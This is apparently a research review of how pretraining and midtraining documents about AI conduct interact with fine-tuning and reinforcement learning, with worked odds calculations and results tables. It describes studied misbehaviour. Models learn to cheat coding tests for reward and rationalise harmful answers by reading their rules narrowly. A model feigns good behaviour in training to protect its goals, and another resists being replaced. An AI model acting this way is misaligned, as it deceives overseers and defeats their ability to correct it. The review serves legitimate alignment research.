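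Reinforcement learning can also make good conduct depend on the reward itself. In a separate experiment, OpenAI used synthetic documents to give a model beliefs about what different parties wanted. In one version, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed the two. The model was then given a task that required a restricted tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. Late in reinforcement learning, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Documents could still change its behaviour at that stage, but they did so by changing its beliefs about the reward.

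### How much supervised fine-tuning decides

Imitation can also very quickly change what a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four open base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed, then averaged these probabilities by topic. The study therefore measures the opinions a model expresses, which may differ from how it would act.

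Supervised fine-tuning changed these opinions early. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of answering neutrally about immigration rose by 38 points and had essentially peaked after 9% of the training. The same model became 15 points more supportive when it trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. Both shifts matched the majority of the relevant examples, which were 72% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca, although the datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

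Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on two standard datasets then had little effect. They attribute this to the pairs of answers, which usually differ in style and seldom in values. However, one method made a model 27 points more supportive of action on climate change, a larger change than Alpaca had produced on immigration.

The researchers then made 9,453 pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. Training on them with DPO strongly reinforced a stance that fine-tuning had already made common, but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite one. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, changed support for immigration by no more than 2 points. PPO penalises drift from the fine-tuned model, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. Developers can set up reinforcement learning to preserve the starting point, so it doesn't automatically outweigh earlier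 training.

Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so their results don't show how much of a base model's outlook remains after its answers change. But if less than a tenth of a fine-tuning run can replace a model's usual answer on immigration, that answer wasn't firmly established, which counts somewhat against the idea that pretraining has lasting effects.

The findings on Gemini are the most direct evidence against attributing a model's dispositions mostly to reinforcement learning. Researchers at Google DeepMind took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning. They compared these with the released models, which had also completed the later stages of training. The two sets behaved very similarly on alignment dilemmas, on harmful and harmless requests, and in a coding environment where the model could cheat. They also behaved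 similarly on 50,000 prompts from real users.

Readers of Google DeepMind's post asked how much of this came from fine-tuning and how much from pretraining, which the comparison can't show. One suggested that the company's safety-related reinforcement learning might be weak, in which case the result would apply only to Gemini. The steady improvement of OpenAI's models in chat also suggests that the balance between training stages varies by developer.

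Even the role of fine-tuning is hard to determine. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that removing fine-tuning examples that show bad habits often works surprisingly poorly, though it should prevent those habits if the examples directly teach them. The researchers studied three traits that appear in Gemini after fine-tuning alone but not in other models: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test. Among the seven possible explanations they consider are that the remaining examples might carry the trait in a less obvious form and that the model might have had the tendency before fine-tuning.

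## Why early data might survive later training, and when reward overrides it

After reinforcement learning, how often a model does something depends on both how often it did so before and how much reward the behaviour earns. For one common form of training, a short calculation shows how these two factors combine, and why each of the three views could be right about some behaviours.

### Starting odds and reward

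Many recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training then looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best π follows in three steps:

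1. Adding a little probability to response y changes the total at the rate r(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β.
2. At the optimum, this rate is the same for every response. If it weren't, moving probability from a response with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the total.
3. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving gives π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

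For a choice between two actions, Z cancels:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward difference / β)

In Tice and colleagues' work, one base model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and another chose it 45% of the time. Suppose each then went through reinforcement learning on that same choice.

| Reward during training | Model starting at 9% | Model starting at 45% |
|---|---|---|
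| Equal for both actions | 9% | 45% |
| 2β more for the misaligned action | 42% | 86% |
| 5β more for the misaligned action | 94% | 99% |
| 2β more for the aligned action | 1% | 10% |

With equal rewards, the full 36-point gap remains, as the lasting-mark view predicts. When the reward for misalignment is large, both models end up misaligned and the early documents make little difference, as the third view predicts. The second model's odds of misalignment are about eight times the first's in every row. The gap in percentage points narrows in the last two rows only because both models' rates are near 0% or 100%.

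The benefit of the early documents is therefore equivalent to a fixed amount of reward, about 2.1β. If the misaligned action earns that much extra reward, the model that started at 9% rises to 45%, the other model's starting rate.

In the second row, the gap grows from 36 points to 44 through arithmetic alone, without either model learning a different motive. Steering also predicts that gaps can grow during identical post-training, but a retained share above 1 is weak evidence for steering unless the gap also grows in log-odds.

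The formula describes where training would end if it ran until nothing more could improve, but real runs stop earlier. Some recipes have no penalty, so β is zero and even a tiny reward advantage would eventually determine the model's behaviour completely. The formula also covers only situations that appear in training. In other situations, behaviour depends on how the model generalises, which early documents could influence even when reward has fully determined what the model does in the training situations.

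### When equal reward doesn't preserve the balance

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues provide evidence in *Echo Chamber* (2025) that real training can depart from this formula. They pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical documents and several sets of worked problems, each with its own recognisable format. Two sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, contained solutions written as code in different styles, and a third contained solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on grade-school maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The format of each answer showed which pretraining data the model was imitating.

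A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched to using only the TinyGSM format within one pass through the problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose most sharply during the switch. But the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of training, so the training had also made its answers somewhat less varied.

Models didn't always settle on the format they used most at the start of later training. One model began by writing 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM format, but it soon switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. A second model, with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in its pretraining data, began with a similar mix, and its TinyGSM answers were also more accurate. But it shifted toward OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate than the first model.

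These two models are a good example of early data influencing later training, although the example only concerns how they write out maths. They looked much alike before reinforcement learning but changed in opposite directions when trained with the same rewards, so a test of the base models would have missed most of the extra data's effect.

The second model is also hard to explain with the formula. Correct answers earned the same reward in either format, so the ratio of correct answers in one format to correct answers in the other should have stayed the same. It probably changed because the model trains on its own samples. If a format happens to earn more reward early on, the model samples it more often, and it then earns still more reward. Another model, pretrained only on TinyGSM, settled on one style of quotation mark for its comments, which presumably doesn't affect whether the answer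 is right. If dispositions behave like formats, training could strengthen or remove a tendency that has no effect on reward, because the tendency happened to appear in answers that earned more or less of it.

The KL penalty did little to prevent this. In most of the runs β was 0.001, so the reward for a correct answer equaled 1,000β. At that setting, an average reward advantage of 0.0021 would, at the optimum, cancel the 2.1β benefit of the documents in the earlier illustration. Removing the penalty gave similar results. Raising β to 0.01 kept some answers in ordinary language, with about the same final accuracy.

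The preferred format also depended on model size. The 1-billion-parameter models tended to settle on ordinary language, even where a smaller model with the same pretraining data had settled on code. Results from a small model may therefore not predict which tendencies reinforcement learning will amplify in a large one.

### Behaviour the model hardly ever tries

Reward can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the model's attempts, a limit known as the exploration problem. Early documents could therefore also have a lasting effect by making a harmful strategy so rare that the model never tries it during later training, and so is never rewarded for it.

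Whether exploration is an obstacle depends on how rare the behaviour is and how many attempts the model makes at each problem. In groups of 16 attempts, a behaviour that the model shows 9% of the time appears at least once in 78% of groups (1 − 0.91¹⁶), so exploration is hardly an obstacle. A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 appears in only 0.16% of groups.

Early data could matter more for strategies with several steps. Suppose cheating on a task takes three independent misaligned choices. A model that makes each choice 45% of the time completes the cheat in 9% of attempts, while one that makes each choice 9% of the time completes it in 0.07%. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model cheats at least once on 78% of problems and the second on about 1%. But in a run with 100,000 groups of 16 attempts, the second model would still cheat in more than 1,000 groups. Early documents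 might therefore delay the discovery of the cheat for a long time without preventing it.

In experiments by Shen and colleagues, reinforcement learning brought out rare chess moves that had started with a probability below 5%. A model still samples a move with a 4% probability often enough for reward to reinforce it, so the experiments don't show that training will find behaviours that are absent. On harder puzzles, training more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, while the correct move stayed outside its top three.

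Bad behaviour can also survive because it is rare, since training can't penalise what the model doesn't do. In one scenario that worries safety researchers, a model recognises that it is in training and behaves well in order to keep its existing goals. There would then be little misbehaviour to penalise, so the goals could survive. Tice and colleagues suggest that good early data might help by starting post-training close to the intended values, giving the model less opportunity to acquire a bad goal and then protect it. They left this idea for future work.

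### Pretraining data that resurfaces

A model can also retain the effects of early data without showing them. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, demonstrated this with leaked test questions. They continued the pretraining of four open models, of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. They trained two copies of each model, one without leaked questions and one whose first 2 billion tokens included the test questions from GSM8K, a maths benchmark, and MBPP, a coding benchmark, five times each.

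Training on the leaked benchmark questions sharply raised the contaminated models' scores, but this advantage had almost disappeared after more than 23 billion further tokens of clean text. The researchers then trained both the contaminated models and their clean copies on the benchmarks' ordinary practice questions, which included none of the leaked ones. The contaminated models again scored higher, whether this training used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Their lead was above 2 points in every case but one and reached 4 points for the smallest model.

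After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked benchmarks, which suggests they had memorised the answers. After reinforcement learning, they also did better, by a smaller margin, on similar benchmarks that hadn't leaked, so they seem to have learned something more general from the leaked questions.

The gaps are small, though. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so by the study's formula, the margin of error on a difference is roughly 3 to 4 points for models with middling scores. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs. The result is convincing mainly because the gap was in the same direction for nearly every model on both benchmarks.

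The experiment shows that a gap can close and then reopen, but knowing the answers to test questions isn't a disposition, and post-training exercised the same skill that the leaked questions taught. For documents about how AIs behave, the closest equivalent would be later training on conduct in related situations. Maths training wouldn't necessarily bring out what those documents had taught.

Statistical tests can also miss traces of earlier data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that had seen test questions during supervised fine-tuning. A standard detection method scored 91% at recognising the leaked questions, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. After the model went through 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the method did little better than guessing, even though the model's accuracy on the tests had risen.

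### Do models spring back?

Alignment elasticity is the stronger claim that a model drifts back towards its pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument for this on data compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can encode that token in −log₂ p bits, so predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space by prioritizing the largest dataset.

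Their theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (such as pretraining text), a much smaller D₂ (such as alignment data), and a still smaller D₃ (later fine-tuning data). As D₃ grows, the model gets worse at compressing both D₁ and D₂, but its compression of D₂ worsens faster, by a factor of roughly |D₁| / |D₂|. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, alignment deteriorates about 1,000 times as fast. The researchers compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

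The theorem treats the model as if it trained on all three datasets together. In practice, models train on them one after another, and the newest data can then overwrite the oldest, which would have the opposite effect. Ji and colleagues also assume that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and they call this assumption the main limitation of their theory.

Even if the theorem holds, it mostly predicts that whatever the bulk of pretraining text teaches will survive, including any bad expectations of AI from the web. It doesn't clearly predict the same for documents written to improve a model's behaviour. Treated as a separate dataset, the documents about well-behaved AI in Tice and colleagues' main experiment would also resist change only weakly, slightly more than the supervised fine-tuning data that followed.

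Ji and colleagues ran two main kinds of experiment. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama models on three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference ranged from substantial (0.227 against 0.323) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). This shows that it is easier to return to an earlier state than to move on to a new one. But every checkpoint had already had some fine-tuning, so the later checkpoints were returning to a stage of fine-tuning they had already passed through.

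In the second kind of experiment, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour (positive film reviews or safe answers) and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most good examples deteriorated fastest and were worse than the others by the time the decline levelled off. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These results support the warning that a small amount of contrary fine-tuning can undo alignment training.

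These experiments are weaker evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because the second round of training taught the bad behaviour directly. A cleaner test would use further training that favours neither good nor bad behaviour. The harmless extra training that Tice and colleagues tried comes closer, and it did not move the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the elasticity theory, argues that some training examples trigger this return much more than others, especially those that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted. This could explain why the harmless training had so little effect, but it would also mean that the return depends heavily on what the new data teaches.

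Fine-tuning leaves lasting traces as well. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines models that were fine-tuned one way and then back until their behaviour matched the original. The probabilities they gave to the first round's data still reflected that training, and models with more first-round training relearned the behaviour faster. This is compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards pretraining alone can't explain it. Whatever lets early documents leave a trace may also let later training leave one, including training on bad examples.

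### How much standard post-training forgets

Early documents can matter later only if post-training preserves some of what the model learned from them. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowledge models lose. They tested nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks, each pair being a model before and after a stage of further training. They counted the questions that a model got right before and wrong after, because an average can stay level while a model loses some facts and gains others. They also subtracted the losses that guessing would produce. On questions with two options, a model that guesses both times would otherwise appear to forget 25%.

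Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, where moderate means 10% to 20% of questions. Teaching base models to follow instructions caused more forgetting of cultural and general knowledge than of other subjects. Training base models to reason caused a similar amount of forgetting, but larger gains in maths and logic. The analysis grouped supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together because they had similar effects. These results suggest that heavy post-training doesn't erase everything a model learned earlier.

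Results were less clear when models that could already follow instructions were given a large amount of further reasoning training. Models trained on a broad mix of data generally forgot little or moderately, while models trained narrowly on code forgot a lot. But some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to follow instructions. For example, when the answer options contained numbers, one family of coding models gave the number instead of the requested letter. Such a model may still have the knowledge, so even a high forgetting score doesn't prove that it was lost.

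Harmon and colleagues also measured only knowledge. A model may retain many stories in which an AI accepts being shut down but no longer be inclined to accept shutdown itself.

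## What happens when later training pulls the other way

Most post-training data is unrelated to the documents a model read earlier, and some of it may favour conduct that those documents describe as wrong. The three views predict different effects from such data. If early documents have a lasting effect, unrelated training should barely change it, and contrary training should need a lot of data to overcome it. If documents mainly settle how a model interprets ambiguous examples, a few unambiguous ones could change the outcome. If reward outweighs early data, a model rewarded for breaking a rule will learn to break it regardless of what it read beforehand.

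### Unrelated training

Brazilek and Tidmarsh studied compassion for animals, partly because ordinary post-training does so little to address it. They generated about 2,500 documents, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news stories. The documents present concern for animal welfare as part of competent decision-making and associate it with AI systems that are helpful, honest and harmless. None of them contains an instruction to care about animals.

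The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open assistant model, on these documents. They trained another copy on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant replies compassionately. The test has 26 questions, some of which don't mention animal welfare. In one, a farmer wants help scheduling a pesticide spray over 1,200 acres of corn. Another language model marks each answer pass or fail on criteria such as whether it offers less harmful alternatives.

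Both copies then went through ordinary instruction tuning that had nothing to do with animals. The table gives their scores as percentages.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 0.5 |

The document-trained model lost 29 points over the first 2,500 examples, while the other model lost none. The next 2,500 closed the rest of the gap, mostly because the other model improved by 10 points. The paper concludes that document training was more resistant to later fine-tuning, but these figures don't support that.

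A 10-point gain from examples unrelated to animals suggests that the test partly measures skill at answering questions. In the same study, instruction tuning alone raised an untreated base model's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%. Better answering skills could explain why the second model caught up, but not why the first fell so far.

The later training was also fairly gentle. It used a quarter of the learning rate used for the documents and adjusted fewer weights. The question-and-answer pairs totaled only 0.19 million tokens, compared with 5.12 million for the documents.

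Tice and colleagues found that much more of their documents' effect survived later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they added their documents to a model that had already learned to be an assistant. Order can't be the whole explanation, because in another of their experiments they started from the base model, and supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion scores. The amount of data seems at least as likely to explain the difference, since even the late runs by Tice and colleagues used about 100 times as many document tokens as Brazilek and Tidmarsh did.

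Reinforcement learning did not have the same effect in that base-model experiment. The researchers rewarded answers that a separate model rated as generally helpful, and the compassion scores held up. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it on answers from another source. If the model's own answers are already compassionate and the reward doesn't penalise compassion, nothing pushes the model to drop it.

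Some effects of the documents also lasted through supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards humans on a separate 15-question test than one trained on documents about urban density, both before and after instruction tuning. So unrelated training doesn't always remove the effect, but in the direct comparison a few thousand ordinary examples were enough to do so.

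### A few contrary examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tests what happens when a small part of the later data contradicts the documents. In its main task, called Dispatch, a model acts as a clerk who assigns trading voyages to crews. Each crew has a skill rating, a list of specialties, a work record and a quoted price. The clerk could follow either of two rules:

- **The Charter.** Rule out any crew that lacks the necessary skill or specialty, or that has already made three voyages that week. Among the rest, choose the crew with the fewest voyages that year. Break ties by the longest wait since the last assignment, then the most deferrals that quarter, then the lowest registry rank. Price plays no part.
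- **Profit.** Choose the crew with the lowest total quote.

The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers train a base model on documents about AI clerks that follow one of the rules, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. A control model gets only ordinary text.
2. All the models go through the same instruction tuning, on about 100 million tokens.
3. The researchers fine-tune them on 8,192 worked assignments in which both rules pick the same crew.
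4. They test the models on assignments where the rules pick different crews.

The clerk's motive is ambiguous in the third step, much as it was in the cheese transcripts in *Model Spec Midtraining*. In a second version of the step, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with ones where the rules conflict and the clerk follows the rule that the documents did not teach. The table shows results for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, after training on 190 million tokens of documents. In the remaining answers, the model chose some other crew or wrote something unreadable.

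| Documents | Worked assignments | Chose the Charter's crew | Chose the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% | 7% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 5% | 92% |
| Neither (control) | All ambiguous | 37% | 55% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% | 82% |
| Neither (control) | 2% favour profit | 5% | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the Charter | 38% | 46% |
| Neither (control) | 2% favour the Charter | 77% | 9% |

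When the assignments were ambiguous, the model's behaviour depended almost entirely on the Charter documents. Just 164 contrary assignments then reduced Charter-following from 90% to 13%, 8 points above the control. More documents barely helped, and with 1 billion tokens of them the rate after contrary examples was only 17%.

The paper gives three different sizes for the contrary data, 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. At the stated 300 to 1,200 tokens each, the 164 assignments would total about 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, so the number of assignments is the more reliable figure. The model learns only from the clerk's replies, which make up about 2% of that text, so no more than about 4,000 tokens, each seen twice, produced most of the effect.

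The reverse case was less one-sided. Contrary examples reduced how often the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. The model still chose the cheapest crew more often than it chose the Charter's, although the researchers describe the change as a reversal.

The difference between the two cases is clearer in odds than in rates, because the contrary examples also changed the control. Compared with the control, Charter documents multiplied the odds of choosing the Charter's crew over the cheapest one by about 19 when all the assignments were ambiguous, and by about 3 with the contrary examples. The equivalent figures for the profit documents are 12 and 10, so they kept nearly all of their effect in this model, even though the rate halved. This seems to be an exception, because in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, the effect of profit documents fell from a factor of about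 6 to under 2, and the effect of Charter documents disappeared.

The rule "choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 assignments in the mixed set, while the Charter fits only 98% of them. The ambiguous assignments fit both rules, so the contrary 2% (164 assignments) are the only evidence about which rule the clerk follows. All of them support choosing the cheapest crew, so they are consistent evidence for that rule rather than a small amount of noise overwhelming a strong value. The steering view predicts that documents will lose influence quickly in this situation. A quick loss is harder to explain on the lasting-mark view.

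Another of the researchers' mixtures is harder to explain this way. It had 80% ambiguous assignments, 10% that favoured the Charter and 10% that favoured profit. Neither rule fits the whole set and the evidence for each is equal, so the documents should have determined which one the model followed. But most of their effect disappeared here too.

Reward hacking may resemble the first, one-sided mixture. Suppose a coding model earns reward for solving most of its tasks honestly and for cheating on 2% of them. "Do whatever passes the tests" explains every reward, while "solve the problem honestly" leaves the rewards for cheating unexplained. If models respond to this evidence as they did in Dispatch, a few exploitable tasks could have a disproportionate effect on the model.

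### Rules that later training leaves out

Developers hope that documents will cover situations they can't demonstrate. To test this, the researchers gave the models worked assignments that all followed the Charter but used only five of its seven clauses. The other two, the weekly limit and the count of deferrals, never decided an assignment. All the models, including the control, learned the five demonstrated clauses, so the documents weren't needed for those.

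On the two clauses that were not demonstrated, Charter documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. The improvement is meaningful, particularly for the larger model, because common sense is not enough to work out that a crew with more deferrals should go first. GLM-4.5-Air still broke the undemonstrated rules about half the time.

About half of the documents also contained worked examples of the Charter. When the researchers replaced the examples of the two missing clauses with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. In a separate run with Gemma 3 12B, they removed the worked examples of every clause, then used ambiguous assignments. Ordinary Charter documents had raised Charter-following from 22% to 65%, but documents without examples raised it only to 37%. Much of the apparent learning from descriptions was therefore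 closer to learning from demonstrations.

In another task, later training made models less likely to use the rules it left out. The researchers invented a programming language called Python 4 and described eight unusual rules in documents. They then fine-tuned models on solutions that used only four of the rules. On problems designed to call for the other four, GLM-4.5-Air used them 75% of the time before fine-tuning, 68% after 256 training examples, and 50% after 1,024. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate fell from 48% to 9%.

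None of those solutions broke the missing rules on purpose, but the models may have learned from hundreds of programs that Python 4 code doesn't follow those rules. Reinforcement learning gave a different result in a reasoning model that at first used all the rules very rarely. Its use of the missing rules rose to around 20%, and its use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%.

### Ambiguous rewards and stated values

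In another Dispatch experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments. This required a model that could already reason well, so they took the weight changes that document training had produced in a base version of Gemma 4 and added them to the released assistant.

After supervised fine-tuning, the version trained on Charter documents chose the Charter's crew 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 percentage points, and both versions mostly chose the cheapest crew. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes much less use of what the model learned from the documents.

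But before either kind of training, the two versions had differed by only 9 points (26% and 17%), although many of their answers at that stage were unreadable. On these figures, supervised fine-tuning roughly doubled the gap and reinforcement learning left it about the same size, which is close to what the odds formula predicts when both rules earn the same reward. This suggests that reward neither erased nor strengthened the documents' effect here.

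With written reasoning, the Charter version had a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after 256 steps. In its reasoning, the model often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes repeating phrases found only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest one anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them.

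Talking to the models would not have revealed the problem. The researchers questioned the GLM-4.5-Air model that followed the Charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time. They asked about individual clauses, how to pick a crew, and everyday choices between keeping a rule and saving money. They also asked how to choose between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether the models would apply the Charter's criteria in an unrelated setting. The two models answered almost identically and endorsed following rules over profit at about the same rate.

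A model can therefore still express the documents' content, and even their values, when its actions no longer reflect them. This weakens evidence of persistence that comes only from asking models questions. The doubt applies partly to Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice results, because their models chose between described actions without carrying any out. In Dispatch, though, the contrary examples trained the model on the same task as the test, whereas most of the post-training in Tice and colleagues' study taught nothing about the tested choices.

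Prompts that told Charter-trained versions of Gemma 3 27B to act as an AI dispatcher, or that mentioned the Charter by name and told them to follow it, didn't make the models follow the Charter more often either. Only a prompt containing the full rules made a clear difference.

### Rewards for breaking the rules

*It's Just a Small Weapon* tests what happens when reinforcement learning rewards a model for breaking rules it has learned. The model is gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI that had already completed its post-training. The researchers combined constitution documents with fine-tuning and 60 steps of judged reinforcement learning, so the effect of the documents can't be separated from the effect of the other training. The results also don't show what effect the documents would have if they were added before post-training.

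The constitution had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favour America. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so the researchers could easily use them to measure how well the model had learned the constitution. After training, the model almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

In the first test, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests that contained a particular cue, and continued to penalise them for answering harmful requests without it. Halfway through the 120 training steps, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests with the cue, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the rates were about the same. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on other prompts during the run slowed the change further, but the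 rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

Even the delay may have had little to do with the constitution's rule against harm, because another model trained without that rule learned to give harmful answers about as slowly. A more general effect of the earlier training, such as a stronger habit of consulting rules, could be responsible.

The second test trained the models in coding environments where they could earn rewards by cheating. The original model had cheated on 3% of one set of impossible coding tasks, and after this training it cheated on 38%. The constitution-trained models also learned to cheat, and mixing constitution questions into about a quarter of the training did not reduce the cheating. Some of those questions were about not gaming a metric, but they were single exchanges, and whatever the models learned from them didn't carry over to long coding tasks.

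The effects of the constitution training lasted better in behaviour that the later training didn't reward. Even after learning to cheat at coding, the constitution-trained models exploited flawed grading on short writing tasks about half as often as the original model did. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more on a test of honesty, while the constitution-trained models barely changed. The cheese preference mostly lasted through both tests. The preference for America often weakened, but this also happened in runs that didn't reward breaking the rules, so the conflict between the earlier and later training can't fully explain it.

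The researchers suggest that this pattern could reconcile their results with earlier reports of persistence, because the later reinforcement learning in those reports did not reward the opposite of what the model had learned. Anthropic's harmlessness run fits that description. The explanation seems right to me, though the constitution-trained models had not improved in every area to begin with. Even before the opposing rewards, two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in an agentic test, and both kinds of opposing training made this worse.

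By the end of the first test, the constitution-trained models gave 92% of their harmful answers after reasoning that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". For the original model, the figure was 34%. The constitution-trained models had kept their rules but learned to interpret them narrowly enough to earn the reward. Putting the constitution back into the prompt didn't restore their refusals.

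The researchers had hoped that giving reasons might protect the rules from later training, so they wrote three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons, one told the model that the rules bound it because they were in its constitution, and one derived the other rules from America's interests. The versions held up about equally well. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explanations reduce the misuse of rules, but the reasons here were rather odd. In the third version, for instance, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. A better moral argument might have protected the rules more, and each version had only one training run.

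Early documents haven't reliably prevented emergent misalignment (bad behavior spreading from narrow training to other subjects) either, in Tice and colleagues' models or in *Shallow Beliefs*. The opposing rewards in *It's Just a Small Weapon* produced almost no severe emergent misalignment, but the original model showed equally little, so the result can't be attributed to the constitution.

### Objections to these tests

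The effect of early documents may be unusually fragile in Dispatch because its rulebook, the Charter, is invented. No other pretraining text supports the Charter, whereas honesty and kindness appear in countless human documents and should be harder to train away. The advantage of an invented rulebook is that prior knowledge can't easily distort the result.

*Model Spec Midtraining* gives a partial answer, because it also tests the effect of adding contrary examples to its safety experiment. In that experiment, documents and fine-tuning taught models to accept being replaced. Without contrary examples, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 6% of trials if it had trained on the documents and 44% if it had not. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the spec, the rates rose to 31% and 65%. The documents' advantage shrank only from 38 points to 34, but the model trained on them became about five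 times as likely to misbehave. With 20% contrary examples, that model misbehaved in 67% of trials, the same rate as before any of this training. Qwen3-32B deteriorated more slowly and returned to its original rate only at 80% contrary examples.

These results are considerably more favourable to early documents than those in Dispatch. They show that documents can still reduce contrary behaviour when the opposing training is limited, though not that documents stop a model from learning it. The fine-tuning examples here included written reasoning, which may have helped, and the models had already been through post-training.

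Most conditions in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* had only one training run. That matters little for a fall from 90% to 13%, which the researchers also saw in two Gemma models, but more for the smaller differences between methods. The instruction tuning was also light. It used a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's post-training and included no preference training or general reinforcement learning. More tuning would have given the documents' effect more time to fade, but it might also have produced an assistant with a firmer character for the documents to build on.

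The researchers also acknowledge that they relied on public methods and that AI companies probably have better ones. Google DeepMind's weeks of failed attempts with Gemini show how much document quality can matter. But much of the favourable evidence also comes from public methods, and it doesn't always replicate. When the researchers repeated the cheese experiment on six open models, they tested whether documents and cheese examples together did more than the two did separately. They found a clear effect in six of twelve cases, a marginal one in another and none in the other five. Llama showed the effect with the pro-America documents but not with the affordability ones.

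## Whether the documents' message matters or only their subject

A news story about an AI that deceives its developers has the message that AIs are deceitful. Training on the story also makes a model more familiar with its subject, including the situation, the temptation to deceive and the vocabulary. If documents about bad AI improve a model's behavior as much as documents about good AI, then familiarity with the topic lasts through post-training, rather than a character learned from the documents.

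### When documents about bad AI helped

When Tice and colleagues spread documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, whatever the system prompt. It also did better than the filtered model. They had expected the model trained on these documents to come out worst.

The held-back textbook questions give the cleanest comparison, because both models chose the misaligned action on 40% of them before post-training. After the same post-training, and with no system prompt, the unfiltered model chose it on 29% and the model with bad-AI documents on 19%.

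The table shows how many percentage points lower each document-trained model scored than the unfiltered model after post-training. The last column is the first figure divided by the second.

| Questions and system prompt | Bad-AI documents | Good-AI documents | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article, none | 8.0 | 21.7 | 37% |
| Article, "AI assistant" | 14.2 | 28.6 | 50% |
| Article, HHH | 12.6 | 24.2 | 52% |
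| Textbook, none | 10.2 | 19.6 | 52% |
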